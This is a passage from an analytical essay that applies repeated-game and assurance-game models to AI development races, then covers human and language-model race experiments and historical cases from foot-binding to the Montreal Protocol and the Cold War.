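So far, a lab has learned of its rival's cheating after one round. If it takes k rounds to find out, the cheater gets T for k rounds before its payoff falls to P. The condition for stable restraint becomes

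δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above and a delay of three rounds, δ must be at least 0.79 instead of 0.5. The delay also hurts a lab that trusts the wrong rival, because it now gets the sucker's payoff three times. Restraint is therefore the better bet only if δ is above 0.84.

A rival can deter a lab from cheating only if the lab gives payoffs that come after the cheating is noticed at least half the weight of payoffs today. The length of a round doesn't matter. If the lab gives next year half the weight of this year, a rival that would notice cheating within a year is just quick enough to deter it, while one that would need two years is too slow.

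Monitoring therefore has to do more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game played once, where it only has to reassure. Each lab would still like to cheat in any given round, and an inspector's report is useful because the other lab can respond to it. A lab that could detect cheating but had no way to catch up afterwards would not deter it.

### A race that can end for good

Suppose each round has a probability h of ending the race permanently, perhaps because somebody builds a superintelligence. If δ measures patience alone, a lab weights the next round by only δ(1 − h). A lab with δ = 0.9 that sees a 20 per cent chance that the race ends in each round behaves as if δ were 0.72.

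Delay and a possible finish together leave very little room. For a lab with δ = 0.9, the largest chance of a finish per round that still allows restraint is as follows:

| Rounds before cheating comes to light | Restraint is possible | Restraint is the better bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 12% | 6% |
| 6 | 1% | Never |

These figures assume that the labs stop earning payoffs when the race ends. If the lab that is ahead at that point also gets a reward, the figures overstate the case for restraint, because a lab would then have the most reason to cheat in the round that turned out to be the last.

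In the repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, whoever is ahead at the finish does get a reward. In each round, AGI arrives with probability h. If it arrives, the payoffs are those of their one-shot game. A country gets A for coming first or B for coming second, minus c if either country accelerated, and a country that holds back alone comes first with probability x. If AGI doesn't arrive, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play again. In simplified notation, each earns r if both hold back and m if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns t.

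If each country has to stick to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable only if

h[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < (1 − h)(r − t).

When the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, the left side is positive. Restraint then requires r > t, so a country must do better in the meantime by holding back with its rival than by accelerating alone. Repetition alone does not encourage restraint here, because neither country can react to the other.

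If they can react, and one breach leads both to accelerate for good, the condition is

c + (r − m)(1 − h)/h > h(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − h)(t − m).

The left side is the cheater's loss from starting a permanent race, which adds danger and ends the interim returns from restraint. The right side is what the cheater gains before its rival reacts, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round and one round of higher returns if it does not.

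In the earlier example, A = 3, B = 1 and x = 0.25, and setting c at 0.2 makes the one-shot game a prisoner's dilemma. If the game is repeated with no interim returns, the condition becomes 0.2 > 0.5h, so restraint is stable as long as h, the chance of AGI in each round, is below 40 per cent. A cheater gets its head start only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts, but it causes the added danger no matter when AGI arrives.

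Interim returns can strengthen or overturn this result. If r = 0.3, m = 0.1 and t = 0.5, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI per round is no more than 45 per cent. If the values of r and m are swapped, so that two racing countries earn more in the meantime than two restrained ones, restraint is never stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, restraint can last if r is greater than m. It is far from obvious whether this condition holds for AI, because a joint slowdown would save companies a lot of money on computing power but would also delay products customers want.

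Abraham and colleagues keep h fixed but acknowledge that it may change as the technology advances. A rising h is a serious problem for an agreement. In the example without interim returns, two countries that hold back while h is 10 per cent would start racing once it passed 40 per cent. If both foresee this, the threat of a future race no longer deters them from racing now, because the race will come anyway, and restraint can break down long before AGI is close.

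### Does an AI race have enough of a future?

A decisive lead of the kind that Aschenbrenner described, and that Katzke and Futerman assumed, would end the repeated game, because an overpowered state cannot punish defection. If a few months of hidden work could produce such a lead, one side could win the race before the other could respond. The labs would in effect be playing once, and whether restraint is possible would depend on the payoffs of that single game.

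The case for repeated play starts from how AI has developed so far. Companies release one model after another, and each release gives rivals, customers and regulators something to react to. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI itself as a sudden change, but they think progress towards it is likely to be incremental, with countries and firms revising their strategies along the way. They also give the country that comes second a positive payoff, since it can adopt the technology later. And if the race has no finish line, as Askell and colleagues thought possible, there is always a next round. Players who also deal with each other outside the race can punish each other without racing in reply. Governments can restrict trade, for example, and customers can take their business elsewhere.

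Releases are an imperfect substitute for inspection, though. They show only what a company has chosen to sell, possibly months after it built the system, and not the models it keeps for its own research. A steady series of releases can therefore keep companies interacting for years, but it may still take a long time for anyone to discover cheating.

Both sides may be right about different stages of the race. As long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, players can respond to a breach by racing in later rounds, so a conditional agreement has a good chance of holding if they trust each other enough to start. As AGI gets closer, the threat of future racing weakens, and so does any agreement that relies on that threat alone.

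However, a known last step doesn't always prevent restraint in earlier steps. The unravelling argument assumes that both sides will race at the end whatever has happened before, which is true only if the last step is itself a prisoner's dilemma. In the running example with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, the last step is an assurance game, and mutual restraint in it is worth 1.80 more to each side than mutual racing. Two labs could agree to hold back at that step if neither had cheated earlier, and to race otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the threat of racing would deter any earlier breach that gained less than 1.80. With a 5 per cent risk, both would race at the last step regardless, so neither could use it as a threat.

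## Races that unfold over time: theory and experiments

In an AI race, unlike a repeated game in which each round starts afresh, a lead gained this year carries over into the next. A slowdown is also worth more if safety research catches up in the meantime. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) included both features in a model of two firms that care only about profit, and asked when such firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

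### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, the highest capability the world can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold, so a firm that is behind does not reduce the risk by slowing down.

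A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. In this model, pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. A firm that slows to this speed alone loses (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows too, it regains (1 − g)β, so each firm loses only (1 − g)(α − β).

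Whether these costs are worth paying depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives. A hazard of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5 per cent chance each year. Because the hazard can rise as a race moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard": the constant rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to a firm. The two costs then separate three cases for firms that start level at the threshold:

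- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms do better by racing together than by pacing together. This is Deadlock, and no lasting pacing is stable.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both stable. The firms prefer pacing, but a firm whose rival always races does best to race too, as in an assurance game.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and universal racing is not. A firm with a lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

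There is no prisoner's dilemma here because each firm can immediately see and match its rival's decision to speed up. If one firm starts racing while the other holds back, both will be racing before the first gains any advantage.

The middle case can cover a wide range of hazard rates. Suppose that slowing together would reduce each firm's annual profit growth by 2.5 percentage points, while slowing alone would reduce a firm's growth by 50 points, because progress mostly takes profit from the rival (g = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.95). Pacing is then stable once the effective hazard reaches 2.5 per cent a year, but universal racing also remains stable until the hazard reaches 50 per cent.

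Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries and favours pacing overall, even though it also makes racing somewhat less dangerous. But it does not guarantee pacing, because when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

### When a leader should slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.0. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between these boundaries, so both outcomes are stable. One firm is at the threshold with a small lead of 0.1 over its rival. It can keep racing or pace while the rival catches up.

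If the rival keeps racing after it catches up, the leader will have to race as well. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's current profit, against 0.3448 from racing straight away. The leader has bought a short period of safety at the price of its lead. If the rival joins in the pacing once it catches up, the model's formulas make slowing down worth 0.370. The same formulas give the other rows of this table:

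| Effective hazard | Race on | Slow, and the rival joins in | Slow, and the rival races on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.370 | 0.379 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.322 |

The leader should race in the top row and slow down in the bottom row, whatever it expects of its rival. In the middle row, the choice depends on how much it trusts the rival, and it should slow down if it sees at least a 17 per cent chance that the rival will also slow down.

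With twice the lead, the leader would need to be 48 per cent confident that its rival would join in, because it would have to wait longer and give up more. With three times the lead, racing would be better than waiting at the threshold even if the rival were certain to join in. Roussel and colleagues found that a large lead makes a leader more careful, but in their model a leader that pauses still has a good chance of winning. Here, a leader that paces while its rival catches up loses its entire lead.

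The starting point also matters, because firms already above the threshold have to pause until it reaches them, and their existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. The example has a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, so if firms discount the future by 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years. Two level firms would then wait for safety to catch up if it took less than about four years, but otherwise both would rather race on.

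### Hidden progress

Companies use and test new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by keeping each advance hidden for a fixed lag, during which it produces neither profit nor danger. A firm can therefore race unseen for that long. In the earlier repeated games, cheating brought extra payoffs only until the other side noticed. In this model the cheater also keeps its lead, because a rival that starts racing later can match its speed but never catch up.

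Below the lower boundary, no lag is short enough to make pacing stable. Above the upper boundary, pacing can be stable at any lag. In between, as long as the hazard stays below the upper boundary however far the race goes, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. In the example where slowing together costs 2.5 points of growth and slowing alone costs 50, the formulas give the following limits for firms that discount the future by 10 per cent a year:

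| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 7 weeks |
| 5% a year | 7½ months |
| 10% a year | 19 months |

Once the lag exceeds the limit, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both still prefer pacing together to racing together, but each would gain by secretly racing against a rival that paces. An outside evaluator who could see unreleased systems and report on them would shorten the lag and could turn the game back into an assurance game. But the evaluator would not bring about pacing, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is above the upper boundary, where joint racing would not be stable if progress were visible.

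The lag results use a weaker test of stability than the three cases above. The test requires only that neither firm gains by changing its plan at the start, so a stable plan can include threats that the firm would not want to carry out later. This makes little difference in the middle case, because a firm that discovers cheating does best to race anyway.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, safety advances on its own at a rate both firms know. Neither firm can speed it up through safety research, and they always agree on where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. Real companies disagree about all of this, and a company that thinks the threshold is far above its own systems will see no reason to slow down.

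The model also has only two firms, no government and no finish line. A lead brings steadily higher profits but never the power to stop a rival altogether. Leaving out a decisive lead probably makes pacing look easier, since a firm that could win outright would not have to worry about its rival's response. But the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, which makes pacing look harder. Fudenberg and Koh note that it would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

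Other models treat time differently. In *Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, a firm that stops can never restart. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) covers a race to deploy a risky technology. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a race in which waiting allows further learning.

### People in a laboratory race

When both pacing and racing are stable, the model does not predict which one the firms will end up with. Experiments can at least show what people do when they face a similar choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited people online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 participants.

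In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk of a setback, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk.

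A single round is Deadlock, but over the whole race the risk can make mutual safety worth more than mutual unsafe development (59 points each, against 68 × (1 − maximum risk)). The table compares two plans, always being safe and always being unsafe. It gives all four payoffs, how confident a player would need to be that the other will be safe, and how often people chose unsafe development from the second round on.

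| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Confidence needed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | None is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game | 3% | 56% |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent should have made safety far more attractive, and the researchers had predicted a difference before they collected the data, but people behaved almost identically. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, would influence how often they were unsafe in the race, but they did not find this either. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, were less safe by about 8 percentage points. This difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison but not in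 the researchers' regressions.

The table leaves out some alternatives to its two plans. Against someone who is always safe, a player can be unsafe once, take a lead of half a step and win at little risk. When the researchers added plans that copy the opponent's last move, always being safe was no longer an equilibrium in any group. At 60 per cent, the only equilibria involved unsafe play throughout. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy, which would have kept both players safe. The 56 per cent in that group is therefore still far from the theory's prediction.

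People responded most to each other's choices. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafely in the previous round. Players who match each other in this way can keep choosing safely, but one unsafe choice can also lead to a series of them.

The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. If both players had been safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices from the analysis. Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would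 have to confirm them.

The most useful finding for real developers is that one competitor's visible recklessness may spread to another even when the danger is large. The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over, because the players were individuals with a few pounds at stake, they could not talk to each other, and a rival's setback could not hurt them.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models in the same race and compared them with the human players over the first five rounds.

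| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages don't show how differently people and models played. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. This is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs, but people did not play this way. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but used a different mix of strategies. Play varied far more between human players than it did between races for most of the models.

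The researchers varied a sentence in the prompt that described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from most cautious to most risk-loving raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's own attitudes to risk, as measured by the gambling task, had almost no connection with how they played.

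It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q in a separate test, the choices depended on which letter stood for which move. Larger models may do better, but sensible-looking moves do not prove that a model has worked out the game.

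Unsafe behaviour did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players increased from three to five. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

### Do models tell the two games apart?

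In the race experiments, players have to work out what kind of game they are in. *GT-HarmBench*, which appeared in February 2026, instead gives models stories that state how good each outcome is for each side. Of its 1,535 scenarios, 490 are prisoner's dilemmas and 317 are stag hunts. Each of fifteen models played against itself. On average, they cooperated 47 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent in the stag hunts, a small difference given that the two games call for different reasoning.

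| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas | Cooperation in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Of these four, only Gemini 3 Flash mostly followed the theory, defecting when defection dominates and usually cooperating when cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where a self-interested player should defect. They may have been responding more to the harm in the stories than to the incentives. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the numbers, models defected in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas on average.

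The researchers also added arrangements meant to improve the results. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side. It raised the rate of choices that were best for both sides together by 31 percentage points across all types of game. Other arrangements could make the results worse in some games. In Chicken, both sides crashed in 6 per cent of cases without help, 26 per cent when they could exchange messages, and 38 per cent when they could sign contracts. A model often chose not to give way when it was told that the other side would.

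These results matter for AI races mainly if executives or officials ask models for advice or let models negotiate for them. The choice of model and the wording of the question could then affect the answer as much as the payoffs do. The results are not evidence about how the companies that built the models would behave. The tested models are also no longer the newest, and one of them, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios.

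### Simulation games

Before these experiments, the richest evidence of how people might act in an AI race came from a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams playing the United States, China and large technology companies took turns choosing policies and research projects, and could keep some moves secret.

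Companies in the game stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When there was a treaty, the person running the game could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources would not. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, a danger that Katzke and Futerman later warned of.

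No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the organisers explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The game's incentives might explain this. Each team had conditions for victory and knew that the game was about to end. A roll of the dice decided whether its AI was safe, and a bad roll did no real-world harm. Ignorance does not explain the teams' choices, because many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so.

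Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose other sources of bias. The same people designed and ran the games, judged the results of players' moves and wrote the study. They filled in standard records for only 17 of the 43 games. Players came largely from groups already interested in AI risk. The games took place before company leaders publicly called for pacing in 2026, so they show how well-informed people imagined a race in the early 2020s.

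Even taking the broken treaties at face value, we cannot tell from them which game the teams were playing. Each team decided in secret whether to comply, without knowing what the others had decided. A team that broke a treaty may have wanted to win, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or it may have expected someone else to break it first, as in an assurance game. An organiser could tell the two motives apart by proving to one team that all the others had complied and then asking for its decision.

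## What past escapes from races show

How a past race ended is poor evidence of whether it was an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because players can race or stop in either. A race can also end because nobody wants the prize any more. To tell the two games apart, historians would have to find out what one side would have wanted to do if it had proof that the other had stopped, and they cannot go back and test this.

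One hopeful argument about AI holds that people have escaped many apparently hopeless races because they were in an assurance game all along. The argument is circular if the only evidence for the assurance game is the escape. If someone calls every success an assurance game and every failure a prisoner's dilemma, no past race could count against their view, and they can't use it to predict how a current race will end.

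### Evidence that does not depend on the outcome

- What did the players say they would do if the others stopped? Private answers from before the race ended are the best evidence, since a player who means to race also has a reason to sound peaceful in public.
- Did restraint last without punishment? In an assurance game, nobody gains by going back to racing alone. But players never have to carry out a threat that works, so restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can look just as voluntary.
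- Did change come quickly once people saw others change? It should in an assurance game, although a new law or a cheap substitute can also move everyone at once.
- Did anything change the payoffs first? If a penalty, a subsidy or a new technology came before the restraint, the race may have been a prisoner's dilemma until then.

### Foot-binding

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bent and bandaged their young daughters' feet into points about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died from it. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that parents continued because a daughter with natural feet could not make a proper marriage, and no family could change this alone.

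In 1835 between 50 and 80 per cent of women in China had bound feet, depending on the area. The country's Manchu rulers had tried to abolish the practice in 1665, with harsh penalties, and again in 1847, but failed both times. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Western women started a national society in 1895, and Chinese reformers started another in 1897 that eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of binding fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

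Mackie explains the pledge with a diagram, illustrated here with invented numbers. Let x be the share of families that have given up footbinding. Binding a daughter's feet is worth 2x to her family, because bound feet stand out more when fewer girls have them. Leaving her feet natural is worth 10x − 3, because more families will accept her as a bride. These payoffs make an assurance game with many players. If everyone binds, a family that stops alone falls from 0 to −3, and if nobody binds, a family that starts alone falls from 7 to 2.

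If 30 per cent of families stop together, they are no worse off than when everyone was binding, since 10 × 0.3 − 3 = 0. Other families will follow without a pledge once 37.5 per cent have stopped, because natural and bound feet are then worth the same. If a campaign convinces people that bound feet are worth 1 less than they thought, and natural feet 1 more, that threshold falls to 12.5 per cent, and a pledge society with 30 per cent of families is large enough to end the practice.

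On the diagram, the temptation to break the pledge disappears only at the higher point, whereas Mackie writes that it disappears once the group is large enough for its members to be better off together. With 30 per cent of families in the society and no campaign, a member who secretly bound a daughter's feet would gain 0.6. Until enough families had joined, members needed another reason to keep their word. Mackie notes that breaking a public pledge damaged a family's honour, so the pledge added a small penalty as well as giving reassurance.

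Some of the evidence that foot-binding was an assurance game dates from before the practice ended. In 1865 the missionary Justus Doolittle reported that some Chinese people thought binding useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry well. This doesn't show what they would have done if everyone else had stopped. Doolittle also called bound feet a sign of gentility that poor families struggled to afford, and in a contest for status, a family might gain by being the only one to bind. The permanence of the change is better evidence, because if families could have gained that way, some should have gone back to binding.

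The speed of the change also fits. General modernisation is a weak explanation for it, because other family customs changed much more slowly. In one survey, parents arranged 54 per cent of the urban marriages that took place between 1900 and 1938, and still arranged 20 per cent of those in the early 1950s.

It is harder to settle whether the payoffs changed first. The anthropologist Hill Gates, whose work Mackie discusses in a footnote, interviewed women who almost never remembered hearing a campaign against binding. Gates argued that binding declined because factory goods replaced the cloth and other products that women with bound feet had made at home. On that account, a bound daughter lost her economic value, and families might have stopped binding regardless of what their neighbours did. Mackie replied that the anti-binding societies could have influenced the countryside indirectly. Both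 found that binding ended quickly in the places where it ended.

Mackie also looked for evidence in a custom that had not ended. In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, about 60 per cent of each sex thought that female genital mutilation should be abolished, yet 66 per cent of the women and half of the men planned it for their own daughters. Mackie called this "a sure sign of being trapped in an inferior convention". It isn't, because people in a prisoner's dilemma would also vote to abolish a practice that they intended to continue. To distinguish the two, the survey would have needed a question about what the students would do if other families had already stopped.

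Mackie's prediction is more convincing evidence. In 1996, Mackie proposed that pledges like the Chinese ones would help to end female genital mutilation in Africa. In a later chapter, Mackie reports learning in 1998 that villages in Senegal had invented the same pledge without knowing the theory, and that it had succeeded in Malicounda and was spreading. Mackie is the one who judged the pledge a success, but had published the theory before hearing of the result.

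### Hockey helmets

Schelling's article *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with a severe head injury to a Boston Bruins player. Professional ice-hockey players knew the danger but still played without helmets. According to the economist Paul Ormerod, one leading player explained to a reporter, "I don't because the other guys don't."

Which game the players are in depends on why wearing a helmet is a disadvantage. If a helmet narrows a player's vision, he gains an edge by taking his off when everyone else is wearing one, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it only makes him look timid, the disadvantage disappears once everyone wears one, and the game is an assurance game. The player's answer suggests an assurance game, since his reason for not wearing a helmet was that the other players didn't. In the original report he also said that nobody would mind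 if the league made helmets compulsory, but this is weaker evidence, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome such a rule too.

The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, but only for new players. Most players already wore them by then, without the threat of a penalty. A few established players apparently preferred to play without one whatever others did, and the last of them retired in 1997. The change took years, and many younger players had grown used to helmets in junior leagues, so habit may explain as much of the change as reassurance that others would wear them too.

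Helmets are also a much easier problem than an arms race. A player without a helmet mainly risks injuring himself, and a player who wears one alone suffers only slight embarrassment and perhaps sees a little less well. When S is only slightly worse than P, a player needs very little confidence in the others to choose restraint.

### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that saved the ozone layer is a clearer case of a race that people changed. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners, were destroying this layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Every country gained if the others gave up CFCs, but each had a reason to keep using them itself. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs that tightened over time. It also banned members from trading CFCs, and products that used them, with non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris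 Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the result as a tipping point, because each country that joined shrank the market open to those outside the treaty.

Lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) present economist Scott Barrett's model of the decision to give up CFCs. To illustrate it, suppose there are 101 countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 1 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.1. No country gives them up alone, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.1. Yet if all did so, each would be better off by 9.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trade makes it worse because production can move to countries that have not given up CFCs.

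Now ban trade between members and non-members, and suppose that losing a trading partner costs a country 0.03. If z of the other 100 countries have joined, a country that joins loses trade with the 100 − z outsiders, and one that stays out loses trade with the z members. Joining is better if

0.1 − 1 − 0.03(100 − z) > −0.03z,

which means that more than 65 others must have joined. A country that joins first loses 3.9, so universal refusal is still an equilibrium. But if everyone has joined, a country that leaves saves 0.9 and loses 3 in trade, so universal membership is now an equilibrium too. The ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a lost trading partner cost less than 0.009, leaving would still pay and the ban would change nothing.

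A ban of this kind leaves the members with a problem of trust. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) point out in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking trade to a shared benefit produces a coordination game at best. The threat must also be credible, and Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may be neither credible nor legitimate.

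Not every country started in a prisoner's dilemma. The United States Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in March 1988. American officials had estimated that the country would gain many times what it spent, mainly from fewer skin cancers, even if it acted alone. For the United States, then, the game was close to Harmony. Sunstein's contrast with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), supports this reading. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol because he expected it to harm the American economy, and he cited a 95–0 Senate vote as proof that the country agreed.

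China and India, by contrast, joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for the change. By September 1999 the protocol had 170 members. Their restraint has mostly lasted without punishment, but this does not show that they would have held back without the trade ban.

### The Cold War as a perceptual dilemma

Many scholars have used the prisoner's dilemma to model the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The psychologist Scott Plous thought that by the 1980s this model was wrong, and that both governments were making the same mistake. In *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous 1993), he defined a "perceptual dilemma" as a situation in which each side most wants mutual arms reductions, least wants to disarm while the other arms, and believes that the other most wants to be the only one armed.

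The table shows such a race as one government sees it. The government's own payoffs come first, followed by those it believes its rival has, ranked from 4 to 1 as before.

| | Rival disarms | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Disarm** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Arm** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first numbers are those of an assurance game, and the second are those of a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believes this table expects its rival to arm whatever happens, so it arms too. The rival sees the same table with the roles reversed, so it also arms. Each then takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right. Martin's description of the AI companies left open the possibility that they are both wrong about each other in this way.

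*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous 1985) surveyed US senators about the value of the possible outcomes. Plous could not survey the Soviet leadership, so he used "surrogate Soviet political elites". He also reviewed both governments' public declarations. He concluded that the two sides did not share one table of payoffs, and that neither side correctly perceived the true value of the outcomes. In the 1993 study, he also asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders preferred, and again judged the perceptual dilemma the better fit.

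None of these groups could establish what the Soviet leaders wanted. Surrogates can be wrong about the people they stand in for, and a foreign legislator's answers show how an outsider sees the race, not what either side prefers. Other Australians gave different answers. When researchers questioned federal parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace groups, respondents more often described the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma. Senators did report their own side's preferences, but few politicians would tell a researcher that they wanted a rival to disarm while their own side kept its weapons.

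Public declarations are even weaker evidence. In *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*, Pilat argues that Soviet arms-control proposals had clear military aims, and that Moscow also used negotiations to gain political and propaganda advantages. A government could propose disarmament for such reasons whether its preferences matched a Prisoner's Dilemma or an Assurance Game.

Evidence for the misperception is easier to find than evidence for the peaceful preferences behind it. Richter, in *Perpetuating the Cold War*, writes that for most of the period each government regarded the other as essentially aggressive and thought it understood only "the language of strength". But each could have been partly right. In the early 1950s the United States developed the hydrogen bomb without first seeking a ban on testing it. According to the psychologist Morton Deutsch, American leaders believed that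 the Soviet Union would have exploited the weapon if it had built one first, and they were probably right. Deutsch saw both a fear of falling behind and a temptation to get ahead, and the combination makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank, in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power* (Frank 1986), named leaders' will to power as probably the chief psychological force behind the race.

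Plous accepted that American and Soviet preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and claimed only that this had changed. The change is plausible, since an extra thousand warheads add little advantage when each side can already destroy the other, and T falls as that advantage shrinks. On his account, though, the Cold War is not an example of two sides that wanted mutual restraint from the beginning.

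The terms of restraint also matter. In the 1960s the United States proposed a partial freeze on weapons that could deliver nuclear warheads. The Soviet government refused, fearing that the freeze would leave it behind. It may have wanted both sides to cut to equal levels but preferred a continued race to a freeze that locked in an American lead. On the terms offered, it was like a player in Deadlock, and better information about American intentions would not have changed its answer.

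If a race is a perceptual dilemma, one side can end it by showing that it wants mutual cooperation. Plous tested this in the laboratory in a second paper titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous 1987). Some players faced an opponent that matched their moves from the start, while others faced one that cooperated unconditionally for a while before it began to match. The initial cooperation increased players' own cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, as the theory predicts. In 1993 Plous recommended that governments try a clear, time-limited series of such cooperative initiatives, so that a side could stop before it lost much if its rival did not respond.

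### The withdrawals of 1991

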